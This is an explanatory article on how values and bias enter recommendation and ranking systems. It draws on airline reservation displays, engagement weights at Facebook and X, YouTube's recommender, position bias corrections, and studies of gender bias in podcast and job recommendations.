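# Implicit Values and Bias in Recommendation and Ranking Systems

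## What does a ranking system do, and what does it mean to call it biased?

A ranking system is software that puts items or people in an order, which affects which of them others are likely to see. Search engines, social media feeds, online shops and hiring sites all use ranking systems. A recommender system is a ranking system that chooses items for a particular user based on predictions about that user. People seldom look far down a list, so the order matters both to the person searching, who may miss a better option, and to whoever offered that option. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out that recommender systems largely determine who sees what a person posts on social media. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers study which goals and which people these systems favour, when that is unfair, and whether it makes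 sense to speak of values "in" software at all.

### Sabre and Apollo

The standard example of a biased ranking system is the airline reservation system. In the 1970s, US airlines began offering travel agents terminals connected to their reservation computers. The years before 1984 were later called the *bias period*, and *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), a study that grew out of an antitrust suit, recounts how it began. The airlines had planned a joint system, but United and American, the two largest domestic carriers, pulled out and built their own systems, Apollo and Sabre respectively. Deregulation then increased the number of flights that might suit any one request, and somebody had to decide which to list first. By 1986, 10,600 agencies had Sabre terminals and 7,400 had Apollo terminals (Los Angeles Times, 1986). *Computer Reservation Systems*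 (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, put the two systems' combined market share in 1988 at 71 percent.

Both systems sold rivals' flights alongside their owners'. American's employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the list even when it was not the best match, and they called using this tendency "screen science". According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), one method was to choose ranking criteria that matched the distinctive features of American's own flights. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display and the market share it brought were the competitive reason for creating the system.

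Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined one such criterion in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), an article that supplied much of the vocabulary later writers use. Sabre and Apollo both ranked connections higher when a single carrier flew every leg. On a trip from Phoenix to London through New York, for example, American could fly both legs but British Airways only the second. The all-American itinerary ranked higher, even though the traveller had to change planes in New York either way. Although the rule named no airline, it pushed down foreign carriers that flew few routes inside the United States and domestic carriers that flew none abroad. Even a small drop could lose a carrier bookings, because each screen held only two to five flights and 90 percent of the tickets that agents booked came from the first screen.

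A similar dispute followed in the 1990s. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) describe an Apollo display that in effect ranked the connecting services of big network airlines above the one-stop flights of smaller ones. An Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to Burbank could appear well below connections that left up to an hour earlier and landed later. Alaska estimated that this cost it $15 million a year. Travel agents had strong reasons to find their customers a good flight, but they worked under time pressure and often did not page through several screens. Their customers never saw the display.

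Federal rules had required unbiased displays since 1984. GAO reported that bias in the order of the list had since been almost eliminated, yet the airlines that owned the systems were still earning at least 9 percent more than they would have without them. The Transportation Department suspected that other parts of the design were responsible. For instance, if an agent left out the airline's code, some functions defaulted to the owner. The ban on biased displays lapsed in 2004, and the present US rule, *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), lets a site favour certain airlines if a notice at the top of the results discloses it. Europe may go further. A European Commission proposal of May 2026, which the European Parliament's *Passenger package* (2026) reviews, would require travel booking platforms to rank by defined criteria.

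### From millions of items to one screen

An airline display sorted flights by criteria such as elapsed time, so in principle anyone with the list of criteria could work out the order by hand. The order of a social media feed is harder to work out because it depends mostly on predictions about the viewer, but the ranking can still be divided into steps.

The system begins by gathering candidates. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, drawing on an account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, describes a platform that takes out posts that break its rules and then cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to about 500 for each user. One common way to make the cut is to represent every user and every item as a list of numbers, arranged so that a user's list resembles those of items the user is likely to want. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) writes the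 candidate set for a user *u* as

$$C(u) = \{\, i \in I \mid \mathrm{sim}(f_u, f_i) \ge \tau \,\}$$

Here *I* is the whole collection, *f* is the lists of numbers, sim measures how similar two lists are, and τ is the threshold for inclusion. Engineers make this stage generous because later stages can discard a poor candidate but can't recover a good one that was left out. Omitting an item at this stage is the most extreme way to rank it low. The Department of Transportation cites an old commercial example, in which the ticket seller Priceline agreed with Delta not to sell rivals' seats on flights to or from Atlanta, Delta's hub.

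For each surviving candidate, the system then predicts how likely this user is to like, comment on or share it, and how long they would spend looking at it. It combines these predictions into one score, usually by multiplying each by a weight the operator has chosen and adding the results. Sorting the candidates by score gives a provisional order.

The operator may then adjust that order by considering the items together. For example, the system can spread out one author's posts if they fill the top of the feed. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization among the aims that companies bring in at this step, so the same software handles both justice and revenue. The last step is display. Sabre's screens, which showed two to five flights, illustrate why this is a separate step: the same order harms the sixth item more when the screen fits five items than when it fits fifty.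 The user's clicks then usually go into the data for later predictions, which makes the process a feedback loop.

The oldest widely used method for making these predictions is collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from those of similar people. Suppose Ana and Ben have liked the same ten films and Ben has also liked an eleventh. The system recommends the eleventh to Ana, without using any information about what the films are about. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) describes a version for a simulated social network. Its recommender uses only likes, leaves out posts that the user wrote or has already liked, and draws on at most 100 users with overlapping likes, without giving priority to those who overlap most. Even minor design choices like these can affect what a system learns. For example, a recommender that uses only likes learns nothing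 from people who read a post carefully but don't press the like button.

Newer systems borrow from language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. The social network X released the code of its main feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated it in May. According to the description that X (2026) published with the code, the feed draws posts from accounts the user follows and from the wider network. A transformer, the type of network on which language models run, then estimates the probability of each kind of engagement with each post, and these estimates still go into a weighted score. X adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a language model made by xAI. An operator can also have a language model rank items directly, by giving it a written description of the user and a list of candidates and asking it to put the list in order. Such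 a ranker can handle an item that nobody has clicked yet, because it works from the item's description, and its order depends partly on what the model learned from its training text.

### Values, aims and stand-ins

*Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) adopts a broad definition of human values from the design literature, as whatever is important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. An embedded value, then, is an end or good that a system's design or operation favours, which doesn't imply that the software cares about anything. The value is implicit if nobody stated it as an aim of the system.

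American's preference for its own flights was an embedded value, and hardly an implicit one after Crandall's testimony. The rule about single-carrier connections is less clear. A programmer might have written it so that passengers wouldn't have to deal with two airlines, without thinking of British Airways. In that case the advantage to carriers with large domestic networks would be implicit, although the code and the resulting list would be the same.

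Four more terms describe how a ranking comes to favour one thing over another. The objective is the quantity that a system is built to maximise. Its makers often cannot measure what they want, such as user satisfaction, so they choose a proxy, a measurable substitute. The usual proxy is engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Exposure is the share of attention that an item can expect from its place in the order. On travel agents' terminals in the 1980s, the few flights on the first screen received nine tenths of the bookings.

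### Two meanings of bias

A statistician calls an estimate biased if it misses in a consistent direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense without being unfair to anyone. Bias in the moral sense is systematic and unfair discrimination against some people or groups in favour of others. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, traces much bad-tempered argument about algorithms to people using one word for both senses, and also argues that statistical bias can cause moral bias.

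Statistical bias and unfairness can each occur without the other. A hiring site might correctly predict that recruiters click less often on applicants with foreign names. Its estimate of clicks then has no statistical bias. If the site sorts applicants by that estimate, it treats those with foreign names unfairly, and a more accurate prediction would not help them.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition covers only the moral sense of bias. They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. It discriminates unfairly if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. An automated credit adviser discriminates on reasonable grounds if it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, but not if it marks people down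 for having ethnic surnames.

Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, a system is biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. Suppose a random glitch corrupts a single credit record, and the applicant happens to have an ethnic surname. The applicant suffers an injustice, but the glitch could have affected anyone and would not pick out the same group next time, so the system is unreliable but not biased. Friedman and Nissenbaum also give an example of a systematic error that was not bias. During the 1991 Gulf War, a software error made American Patriot missiles less accurate the longer they ran, and 28 people died in an attack that the missiles failed to stop. The error falls outside the definition because it did not unfairly discriminate against anyone.

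Stinson gives an example closer to ranking, the simple case of alphabetical order. School boards in the Toronto area used it in 2020 to assign pupils to online classes. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Using US census data from 2000, Stinson calculated that 6.8 percent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 percent of white people. A surname's first letter can therefore act as a proxy for race without anyone intending it. Stinson also supervised the last alphabetical section of a large university exam, where nearly all of the roughly 80 students with names in Z were Asian. Their hall had the same lighting and desks as the others, so the sorting didn't disadvantage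 them, even though it was as systematic as in Toronto.

The words "unreasonable or inappropriate" cause most of the difficulty, because they assume some standard for a proper order. The single-carrier rule was systematic, and Friedman and Nissenbaum judge it unfair because the traveller to London is equally inconvenienced on either airline. The Department of Transportation, however, defined display bias as ranking by anything other than neutral criteria that reflect what consumers generally prefer. If most passengers would rather stay with one airline, perhaps because it must look after them when the first leg is late, the rule might meet the department's standard but not Friedman and Nissenbaum's. Which verdict is right depends partly on what passengers prefer and partly on how much weight a fair list should give to the airlines' interests.

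### Where bias comes from

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes, practices or institutions that exist independently of the system, usually before it. It can come from society at large or from an individual who influences the design, and it mostly enters unintentionally, as Simon and colleagues note in their summary. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, from using an algorithm outside the setting it was made for, or from forcing something qualitative into numbers. Emergent bias appears in use, typically some time after the design is finished, because social knowledge has changed or the actual users differ from those the designers had in mind.

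The airline systems can illustrate all of these. Before any agent had a Sabre terminal, American already wanted to sell its own seats, so the preference for its flights was preexisting, and unusual only in being so deliberate. The small screen was a technical constraint. Agents could see only a few options at a time, so any ranking that regularly put the same airlines on later screens would hurt them, whatever its designers thought of those airlines. Friedman and Nissenbaum illustrate emergent bias with a hypothetical reservation system built for airlines that all fly national routes. A preference for single-carrier connections treats these airlines alike, but once international airlines join, the same rule puts them at a disadvantage.

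It is a little suspicious that one case fits every heading so well. Stinson develops this objection with Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected jolts while the phone's owner was driving and sent their locations to a central system for allocating road repairs. The app was meant to make the allocation fairer, but smartphones were much more common in wealthy neighbourhoods than in poor ones, so potholes in wealthy neighbourhoods were more likely to be reported. The bias could be called preexisting, because the unequal spread of phones came first; technical, because the app depended on hardware that only certain phones had; or emergent, because the designers expected users with different means from those of the actual users. Stinson finds it hard to say which label fits, and concludes that the scheme is too coarse for present needs.

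Stinson would rather ask at what stage the bias enters, and treat blame as a separate question. The stages are the choice of problem, the collection of data, the design of the algorithm, the building of the model, and its use. Street Bump fits fairly comfortably under data collection. The objection to Friedman and Nissenbaum's headings seems right as far as it goes, since they overlap and don't suit anyone who needs to file each case in exactly one place. They work better as a list of places to look for bias. Simon and colleagues relay a complaint that researchers on fairness in machine learning focus mostly on preexisting bias and neglect the technical and emergent kinds. Each description of Street Bump's bias also suggests a different response. A roads department can do little if the trouble is that poorer residents have fewer smartphones, but if the designers misjudged who would be using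 the app, it can send inspectors to the streets from which no reports arrive.

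## How do the designers' choices put values into a ranking?

The weights in a feed's score are a convenient place to begin, because each one is a single number that somebody chose. For an item *i* and a user *u*, the usual weighted score is

$$\mathrm{score}(i,u) = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid i,u)$$

Here *a* runs over the predicted actions, *P* is the estimated probability of each, and *w* is its weight. A trained model estimates the probabilities from records of what people did. The weights can't be estimated in the same way, because records of likes and replies don't show how many likes a reply is worth.

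Suppose a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B the chances are 0.04 and 0.03. If both actions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. If the operator raises the weight of a reply to 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so B comes first, although the predictions about the user are the same as before. Writing *w* for the reply weight, the posts tie when

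$$0.10 + 0.01w = 0.04 + 0.03w$$

which gives *w* = 3. An operator who goes above 3 is treating one expected reply as worth more than three expected likes. Perhaps the operator believes that conversation is good for people, or perhaps people who get replies open the app more often and see more advertisements. The order is the same either way, and the number alone doesn't reveal which reason lay behind it.

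Weights also compensate for how often each kind of engagement happens, which makes them harder to interpret. People like posts far more often than they reply, so with equal weights, likes would dominate the score. In documentation from 2023, Twitter explained that it had originally set its weights so that each kind of engagement contributed about equally to the average score, and had since adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Equalizing the contributions is still a value judgement, because it gives replying, which few people do, as much influence over the order as liking, and somebody could reasonably have wanted a different balance. The later adjustments depend instead on a judgement about which metrics to improve.

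### Weights at Facebook and X

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would give priority to "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and relatives. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, the company scored these interactions with points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. The company then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

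The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. It cut the angry face to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. In September 2020 Facebook cut the angry face to zero and set the loving and sad faces at two. Facebook had stated openly that it wanted to bring friends together, but it had never stated that anger should count five times as much as a like. That weight seems to have followed from giving all the emoji the same number, which makes it a fairly clear implicit value.

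Facebook's weights were leaked. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Twitter first released code in March 2023, and its documentation included a table of weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* described the high weight on negative feedback as good for users, who could improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. It also warned that platforms often change such weights, and Twitter had already updated the table once.

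Researchers at New York University pointed out in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that the code lacked key parameters, the trained models' weights and the data. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a personal website about the older code, shows that the main repository held only a placeholder of 0.0 for each action, and that the company could set the real value anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000 without deploying new code. Readers did find labels that marked accounts as Republican or Democrat. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to comments in the code, engineers used the labels only for measurement, to check that changes didn't hurt one group more than another. Elon Musk, the owner, had not known about the labels and objected to dividing people this way, but without some such division it is hard to check whether a change favours one party.

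The January 2026 release covered the newer, transformer-based system, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* criticized it for not showing which interactions X had trained the model on, or from what period. heise online also thought the timing was no accident, since the EU had fined X 120 million euros for poor transparency a few weeks earlier. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, media researchers in Hamburg doubted that publishing part of the code would resolve the old accusations of favouritism, because the Grok model's role in setting priorities was unclear. Their doubt applies to learned rankers in general. When engineers replace hand-written rules with a trained network, many of the system's preferences move from the code into the network's parameters, so reading the code won't reveal them.

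X's May 2026 update added, among other things, the sources of its advertisements and suggested accounts, and data on "brand safety", meaning whether advertisers would want to appear beside a post. X released the weights in August. According to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, that release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and included the filters and the model's configuration. X also began letting people who post regularly download a file of the labels it had put on their accounts and posts.

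The table compares Twitter's figures from April 2023 with those from August 2026, which Social Media Today took from a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code.

| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Copy the link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for any of these three | −43 |
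| Mute | | −59 |
| Block | | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one particular viewer will do something, not the number of other people who have done it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, explains that many people got this wrong in August when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly matter without a large weight.

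Even so, small probabilities can decide the order. Under the August weights, post A from the example above scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and post B scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. If the model also predicts a three in 10,000 chance that this viewer will report B, the penalty is about 0.07 and B drops just below A. At two in 10,000, B would stay above A, so the order depends on whether the model's estimates are accurate enough to separate the two risks.

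X has kept changing the weights. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model's help, reported in early December 2026 that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708. The penalty for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72. The first two increases were exactly 10 percent and the last was about 5 percent, which looks more like trial and error than a considered view of how much annoyance a reply is worth. The same release connected the feed to labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X, predicted replies to a post with that label don't count, so the company now distinguishes the replies it wants from those it doesn't. Mick could not confirm that the change was live, because the last switch is missing from the public code.

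### What people do and what they want

Nearly every term in such a formula measures something people do, which the operator takes as a sign of what they want. Economists call preferences inferred from behavior revealed preferences, an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. Stated preferences are the ones people report when asked. The two can differ. For example, a person may sincerely want to read less celebrity gossip but still click on it.

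Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that a platform can produce a feed people regret using even when its only goal is to make them happy. In their model, the platform can observe only users' engagement. Each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the next item, and a considered side, which cares whether the time was well spent. The considered side decides whether to open the app, but once the user is scrolling, the impulsive side can keep them there.

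In a simplified version with invented numbers, the first ten items in a session are each worth 2 to the considered side, and later items are worth nothing. Each item also takes time that would have been worth 1 elsewhere. A user with perfect self-control would stop after ten items, ahead by 10. After the tenth item, a real user views another with probability *p* each time they could stop, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) worthless items on average. If *p* is 0.5, the user views 11 items on average and ends up ahead by 9.

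Suppose the platform now tests two changes. One improves the content, so that the user's interest lasts for 15 items. The other makes it harder to stop watching, for instance by starting the next video automatically, and raises *p* to 6/7. Both changes lengthen the average session from 11 items to 16, but the user is ahead by 14 after the first and by only 4 after the second. In an experiment that measured session length, the two changes would look equally good.

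If the platform keeps going in the second direction, engagement rises further while the benefit to the user shrinks. At *p* = 0.9 the user views 19 items and gains 1. At 0.92 the session would leave the user worse off, so a user who foresees this deletes the app, and engagement falls to zero after a long run of apparently successful changes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's full model also produces this sudden quitting, along with long sessions from which users get very little. The first change raised both engagement and welfare, so engagement isn't always misleading. Whether higher engagement benefits the user depends on which features of the content the platform changed, and engagement figures alone don't show that.

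The model counts only the considered side's satisfaction as the user's real interest. This simplifies the mathematics but is open to dispute, because people can judge their own pleasures too harshly. Stated preferences also have problems. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that controls that do nothing can leave users more satisfied, and that users may not notice large effects from controls that work. It also raises the case of someone with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. If research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people with the disorder, following the stated preference could do harm, but overriding it means the platform has inferred that the person is ill and acted on that guess.

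Engagement also mixes actions with different meanings. A reply may be a thank-you or an insult, and a weight on replies rewards both. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traces the feed's conflict with users' values to such tensions between forms of engagement.

### Choices around the formula

A post benefits from these weights only if it is eligible for the feed. X keeps its eligibility rules separate from the score, and they are stricter for authors the viewer doesn't follow. JOPR counted 26 checks that X skips when the viewer follows the author. Some of these are spam filters that X has tuned to catch as much as possible, so they also catch innocent posts. X accepts such mistakes when it recommends posts from strangers, but not when they would hide a post from a follower. This policy is defensible, but it is harder on a newcomer with no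 followers than on an author with a million. An earlier version of the code cut the reach of posts with "offensive" text by 80 percent, as Social Media Today reported, and X did not define the word.

Designers must also decide what counts against an item. Most people who dislike a post scroll past it, so the signals with large penalties come from the minority who open a menu and complain. Viewing time counts in a post's favour, at 0.004 per second in the August code, whether the viewer is fascinated or appalled. The earlier version of X's code penalised posts that contained links, even links to good articles that a reader might have been glad to leave X for.

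Designers also choose the period over which the objective measures results. A click comes within seconds and is easy to trace to one post, but a cancelled subscription may come months later, after thousands of recommendations, and it is very hard to say which of them was responsible. Stray and colleagues note that subscription services need to keep their users but that current designs struggle with long-term outcomes. They add that entertaining content may satisfy people now when informative content would serve them better later, and that the benefits to society often take longer still. Short periods also affect authors. X tries out some new posts on strangers, but according to Mick this trial lasts only for the first two hours or 200 views, which makes it easier for a joke to succeed than a long argument.

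A recommender also serves several parties at once. Stray and colleagues list users, content producers, platforms and people who don't use the system. X's formula has terms for what the viewer may do, and later adjustments account for the other parties. In the August code, X could lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, which helps new authors and perhaps keeps them posting. Each additional post by the same author in one feed lost part of its score, down to a floor of 25 percent. Advertisers benefit from being considered last, because X can move ordinary posts after the ranking is complete so that advertisements appear only next to suitable ones.

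In 2023, Twitter's score included a multiplier for verified accounts, a status that Twitter was by then selling. The first change an outsider proposed to the public code was to reduce this multiplier. Jonathan Stray suggested, as CSMaP reported, that US regulators might require Twitter to label the boosted posts as advertisements if the boost counted as paid promotion. People outside the system fare worst. A popular post may slander someone who has no account, and none of the predictions in the score concern that person.

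Designers also make choices about the interface that seldom look like choices about values. X opens on the algorithmic feed, so users who want a different one have to look for it. The available buttons determine which reactions the system can record, so a feed can't give weight to "this changed my mind" unless users have a way to express it. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported a change in July that affects whose replies readers see first under a post, even if the feed itself stays the same. When X asks users about their feeds, it puts the survey at position 12, so it misses people who stop scrolling before then and may have the most to complain about.

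### Engineering decisions at YouTube

YouTube's engineers have published papers about their recommender, so readers can trace some small technical decisions and the norms that came with them. Such decisions can affect much of what people watch. In 2018 Neal Mohan, the company's product chief, said that over 70 percent of viewing time came from recommendations.

Some of the norms are older than YouTube. In 1983 the computer scientist Elaine Rich described Grundy, a program that recommended novels by matching a profile of the reader to descriptions that people had written of each book. GroupLens, a collaborative filter for online news that Paul Resnick and colleagues presented in 1994, used no such descriptions and relied instead on the assumption that "people who agreed in the past will probably agree again". This saved a lot of work, and a site with millions of new videos could not have employed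 enough people to describe them all. But a system that uses only behaviour cannot distinguish a true video from a false one that the same people enjoy, which probably helps explain why platforms later found misinformation so hard to deal with. Assuming that past agreement will continue also treats people's tastes as more settled than they may be, or than people may want them to be.

Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described YouTube's recommendation system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). To train it, they counted a completed video as a sign of approval. YouTube also had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, but these produced far less data, and the engineers wanted enough to recommend obscure videos as well. Their reason was a good one, but choosing the signal with more data also meant that what viewers did counted for more than what they said.

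"Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations" describes a system whose final ranking is based on how long someone is predicted to watch. The paper says that ranking by clicks tends to promote deceptive videos that people open and then abandon. Ranking by viewing time corrects for this and so protects viewers from a kind of dishonesty. It also favours makers of long videos over someone who can answer the same question in 40 seconds, though nothing in the paper suggests that anyone intended this.

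The designers also had to decide how many training examples to take from each person. Heavy users generate far more viewing records, so a model trained on all the records would mostly learn their tastes. Covington, Adams and Sargin took a fixed number of examples from each user, which gave everyone equal weight in training, something like one person, one vote. They reported that this improved their results in live tests. If it had made the results worse, the company might well have weighted people by how much they watched, and viewers would have had no way of knowing.

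## How does training data carry bias into a ranking?

YouTube's engineers could choose how many viewing records to take from each person, but every record was of a video that somebody had already come across. Most behaviour logs similarly lack responses to items people never saw. A shoe shop's log shows which of the displayed shoes people clicked, but not what they would have thought of a pair on page nine if they never got that far. The missing responses aren't a random sample, because an earlier ranking affected which items people had a chance to respond to.

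Similar gaps appear wherever past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, discuss universities that build models to predict student success. A university has grades only for the applicants it admitted, so if its staff used to reject good applicants from certain schools, the mistake will not show up in the grades.

### Position and popularity

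Position bias is people's tendency to notice and click an item more often the higher it appears in a list. Suppose a cooking site has two soup recipes, lentil and tomato, and each gets a click from 20 percent of the people who notice it. The site happens to list lentil first. Out of 100 visitors, 90 notice the top slot and 30 notice the one below, so lentil gets 0.2 × 90 = 18 clicks and tomato 0.2 × 30 = 6.

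A site that learns from raw clicks will estimate that lentil is three times as appealing as tomato and keep it on top. After 1,000 visitors the count is 180 to 60, so the site has ten times as much data supporting a difference that doesn't exist. Tomato could be a much better recipe and still get fewer clicks. If half the people who noticed it clicked, it would get 15 clicks per 100 visitors, compared with lentil's 18. To match lentil, it would need clicks from 60 percent of the people who noticed it, which is three times lentil's rate.

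The usual correction divides each recipe's clicks by the chance that a visitor noticed it:

$$\frac{18}{0.9} = 20 \qquad\qquad \frac{6}{0.3} = 20$$

Each result is an estimate of how many clicks the recipe would have received if all 100 visitors had noticed it, and the two recipes now have equal estimates. Statisticians call this method inverse propensity weighting.

The correction works only if the site knows that 90 percent of visitors notice the upper recipe and 30 percent notice the lower one, and a click log doesn't contain those figures. The same 18 and 6 clicks would appear if every visitor noticed both recipes and lentil were three times as appealing as tomato. To tell these situations apart, the site has to vary the order, for instance by swapping the recipes for some visitors at random. If it instead guesses that 60 percent of visitors notice the lower recipe, tomato's corrected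 figure is 10 and it looks half as appealing as lentil.

Rarely noticed slots are a problem even when the site knows exactly how likely visitors are to notice them. Suppose an equally good recipe sits in the fortieth slot, which 1 percent of visitors notice. After 100 visitors, there is about an 82 percent chance that it has no clicks and a corrected figure of zero. Otherwise, its corrected figure is 100 or more. The average over many such recipes is right, but the estimate for any one of them is nearly useless. For a recipe that nobody could have seen, the formula divides zero by zero.

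The formula also assumes that position affects only whether people notice an item. But some people click the top result because they trust the site's ranking, and dividing by the chance of noticing doesn't remove that advantage. Corrected clicks still don't measure quality, because they include clicks attracted by a misleading photograph.

Popularity bias is a system's tendency to recommend popular items more than users' liking for them justifies. A song that most people love should appear often, so popularity alone doesn't show bias. Feedback loops like the soup example can produce this bias, because items that happen to be placed high early on get used more, and the system then counts that use as popularity. New items have the opposite problem, called the cold start, because collaborative filtering can't recommend something that nobody has used yet. Stinson treats both as biases of the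 algorithm, since the recommender itself makes the record of use uneven. Stinson also cites a 2019 study which suggests that Google Scholar may have narrowed what researchers cite. Since Google Scholar's release, a larger share of citations has gone to the most-cited 5 percent of papers, and a smaller share of papers gets cited at all. Academic publishing changed in other ways over the same years, so the search engine may not be the main cause.

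### Groups with little data

A model usually makes less accurate predictions about people who are rare in its data. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university that measures students' needs with a survey handed out at the counselling service. Students who never go there will hardly appear in the data, so the model will serve them badly.

Designers can make this worse by judging a model on its average accuracy, a choice that Stinson argues favours majorities. Suppose 900 of a music service's 1,000 listeners mostly want songs in English and 100 mostly want songs in Tamil. One model predicts likes and dislikes correctly 90 percent of the time for the English listeners and 50 percent for the Tamil listeners, for an average of 86 percent. Another is correct 85 and 80 percent of the time, for an average of 84.5 percent. A team that picks the higher average will choose the first model, which does no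 better than random guessing for the Tamil listeners.

Collecting more data can reduce errors caused by a shortage of data, but some errors have other causes. Stinson describes a demonstration on artificial data with a large, spread-out group of points and a small group some distance away. A standard method for finding two clusters puts both cluster centres inside the large group, because that minimises the total distance from points to centres, and the small group contributes little to that total. This happens even though the data are complete and accurate.

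Plentiful data can also record the wrong thing. Fazelpour and Danks point out that if a university's measure of success includes teachers' informal impressions, the model will learn to predict those impressions and may create a gap between groups that perform equally well. Gabbrielle Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* mentions a program that St George's, a London medical school, used to screen applicants in the 1980s. Its makers had carefully studied how the staff chose applicants, and the program unfairly rejected women and people with names that didn't sound European.

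### Gender in recommendations and job advertisements

Listening habits can act as a proxy for gender, so a recommender can pick up users' gender even when it isn't an input. Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed this at Spotify in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, using a podcast recommender that represents each user and each podcast as a list of numbers. They trained one version with users' gender as an input and another without it. They then sampled 9,500 women and 9,500 men and had a simple classifier guess each user's gender from the list of numbers alone. The classifier was right 99.3 percent of the time for the version with gender and 82 to 83 percent for the version without, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

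The podcasts' numbers also encoded gender. Beattie and colleagues found the direction in which men's lists of numbers differed from women's, and the podcasts clustered along it too, though less sharply. They chose to examine true crime, whose audience is mostly women, and sport, whose audience is mostly men. These associations reflect real listening, but they could still lead a recommender to offer true crime to a woman who has never shown any interest in it, and other software that reuses the same numbers would inherit the associations. The study examined only the stage that gathers candidates, so it doesn't show how much the final lists differed.

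For *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) created 2,240 fictitious job seekers on China's four largest job boards, in pairs that were identical except for gender and a matching name. Both members of a pair wanted the same type of job in the same city and logged in at the same time. Their lists of recommended jobs overlapped by 87.6 percent. Across all recommendations, the jobs shown to women paid 0.2 percent less and asked for 0.9 percent less experience. Among the jobs that only one member of a pair saw, those shown to the man paid about 1.5 percent more. Jobs shown to women more often asked for patience, carefulness or good looks, while those shown only to men more often mentioned leadership and work under pressure.

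These gaps are small, partly because each pair had asked for the same narrow type of job. The study couldn't show whether the boards would steer a woman with vaguer plans towards a different occupation. The gaps were present in the first lists, before anyone had clicked or applied, and the profiles differed only in gender and name, so most of the difference must have come from the boards' matching software using the declared gender. Chinese law permits this, so the software didn't need a proxy for gender.

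Zhang and Kuhn then used every profile to apply to its top ten recommendations, three times over eight weeks. This makes the study a rare test of a feedback loop on working systems. The gap in stereotypically female wording grew, but the other gaps didn't clearly grow. Real applicants might weaken the loop by ignoring the stereotyped suggestions. But if they follow them, their applications will look like evidence that women prefer such jobs, even though women and men saw different advertisements.

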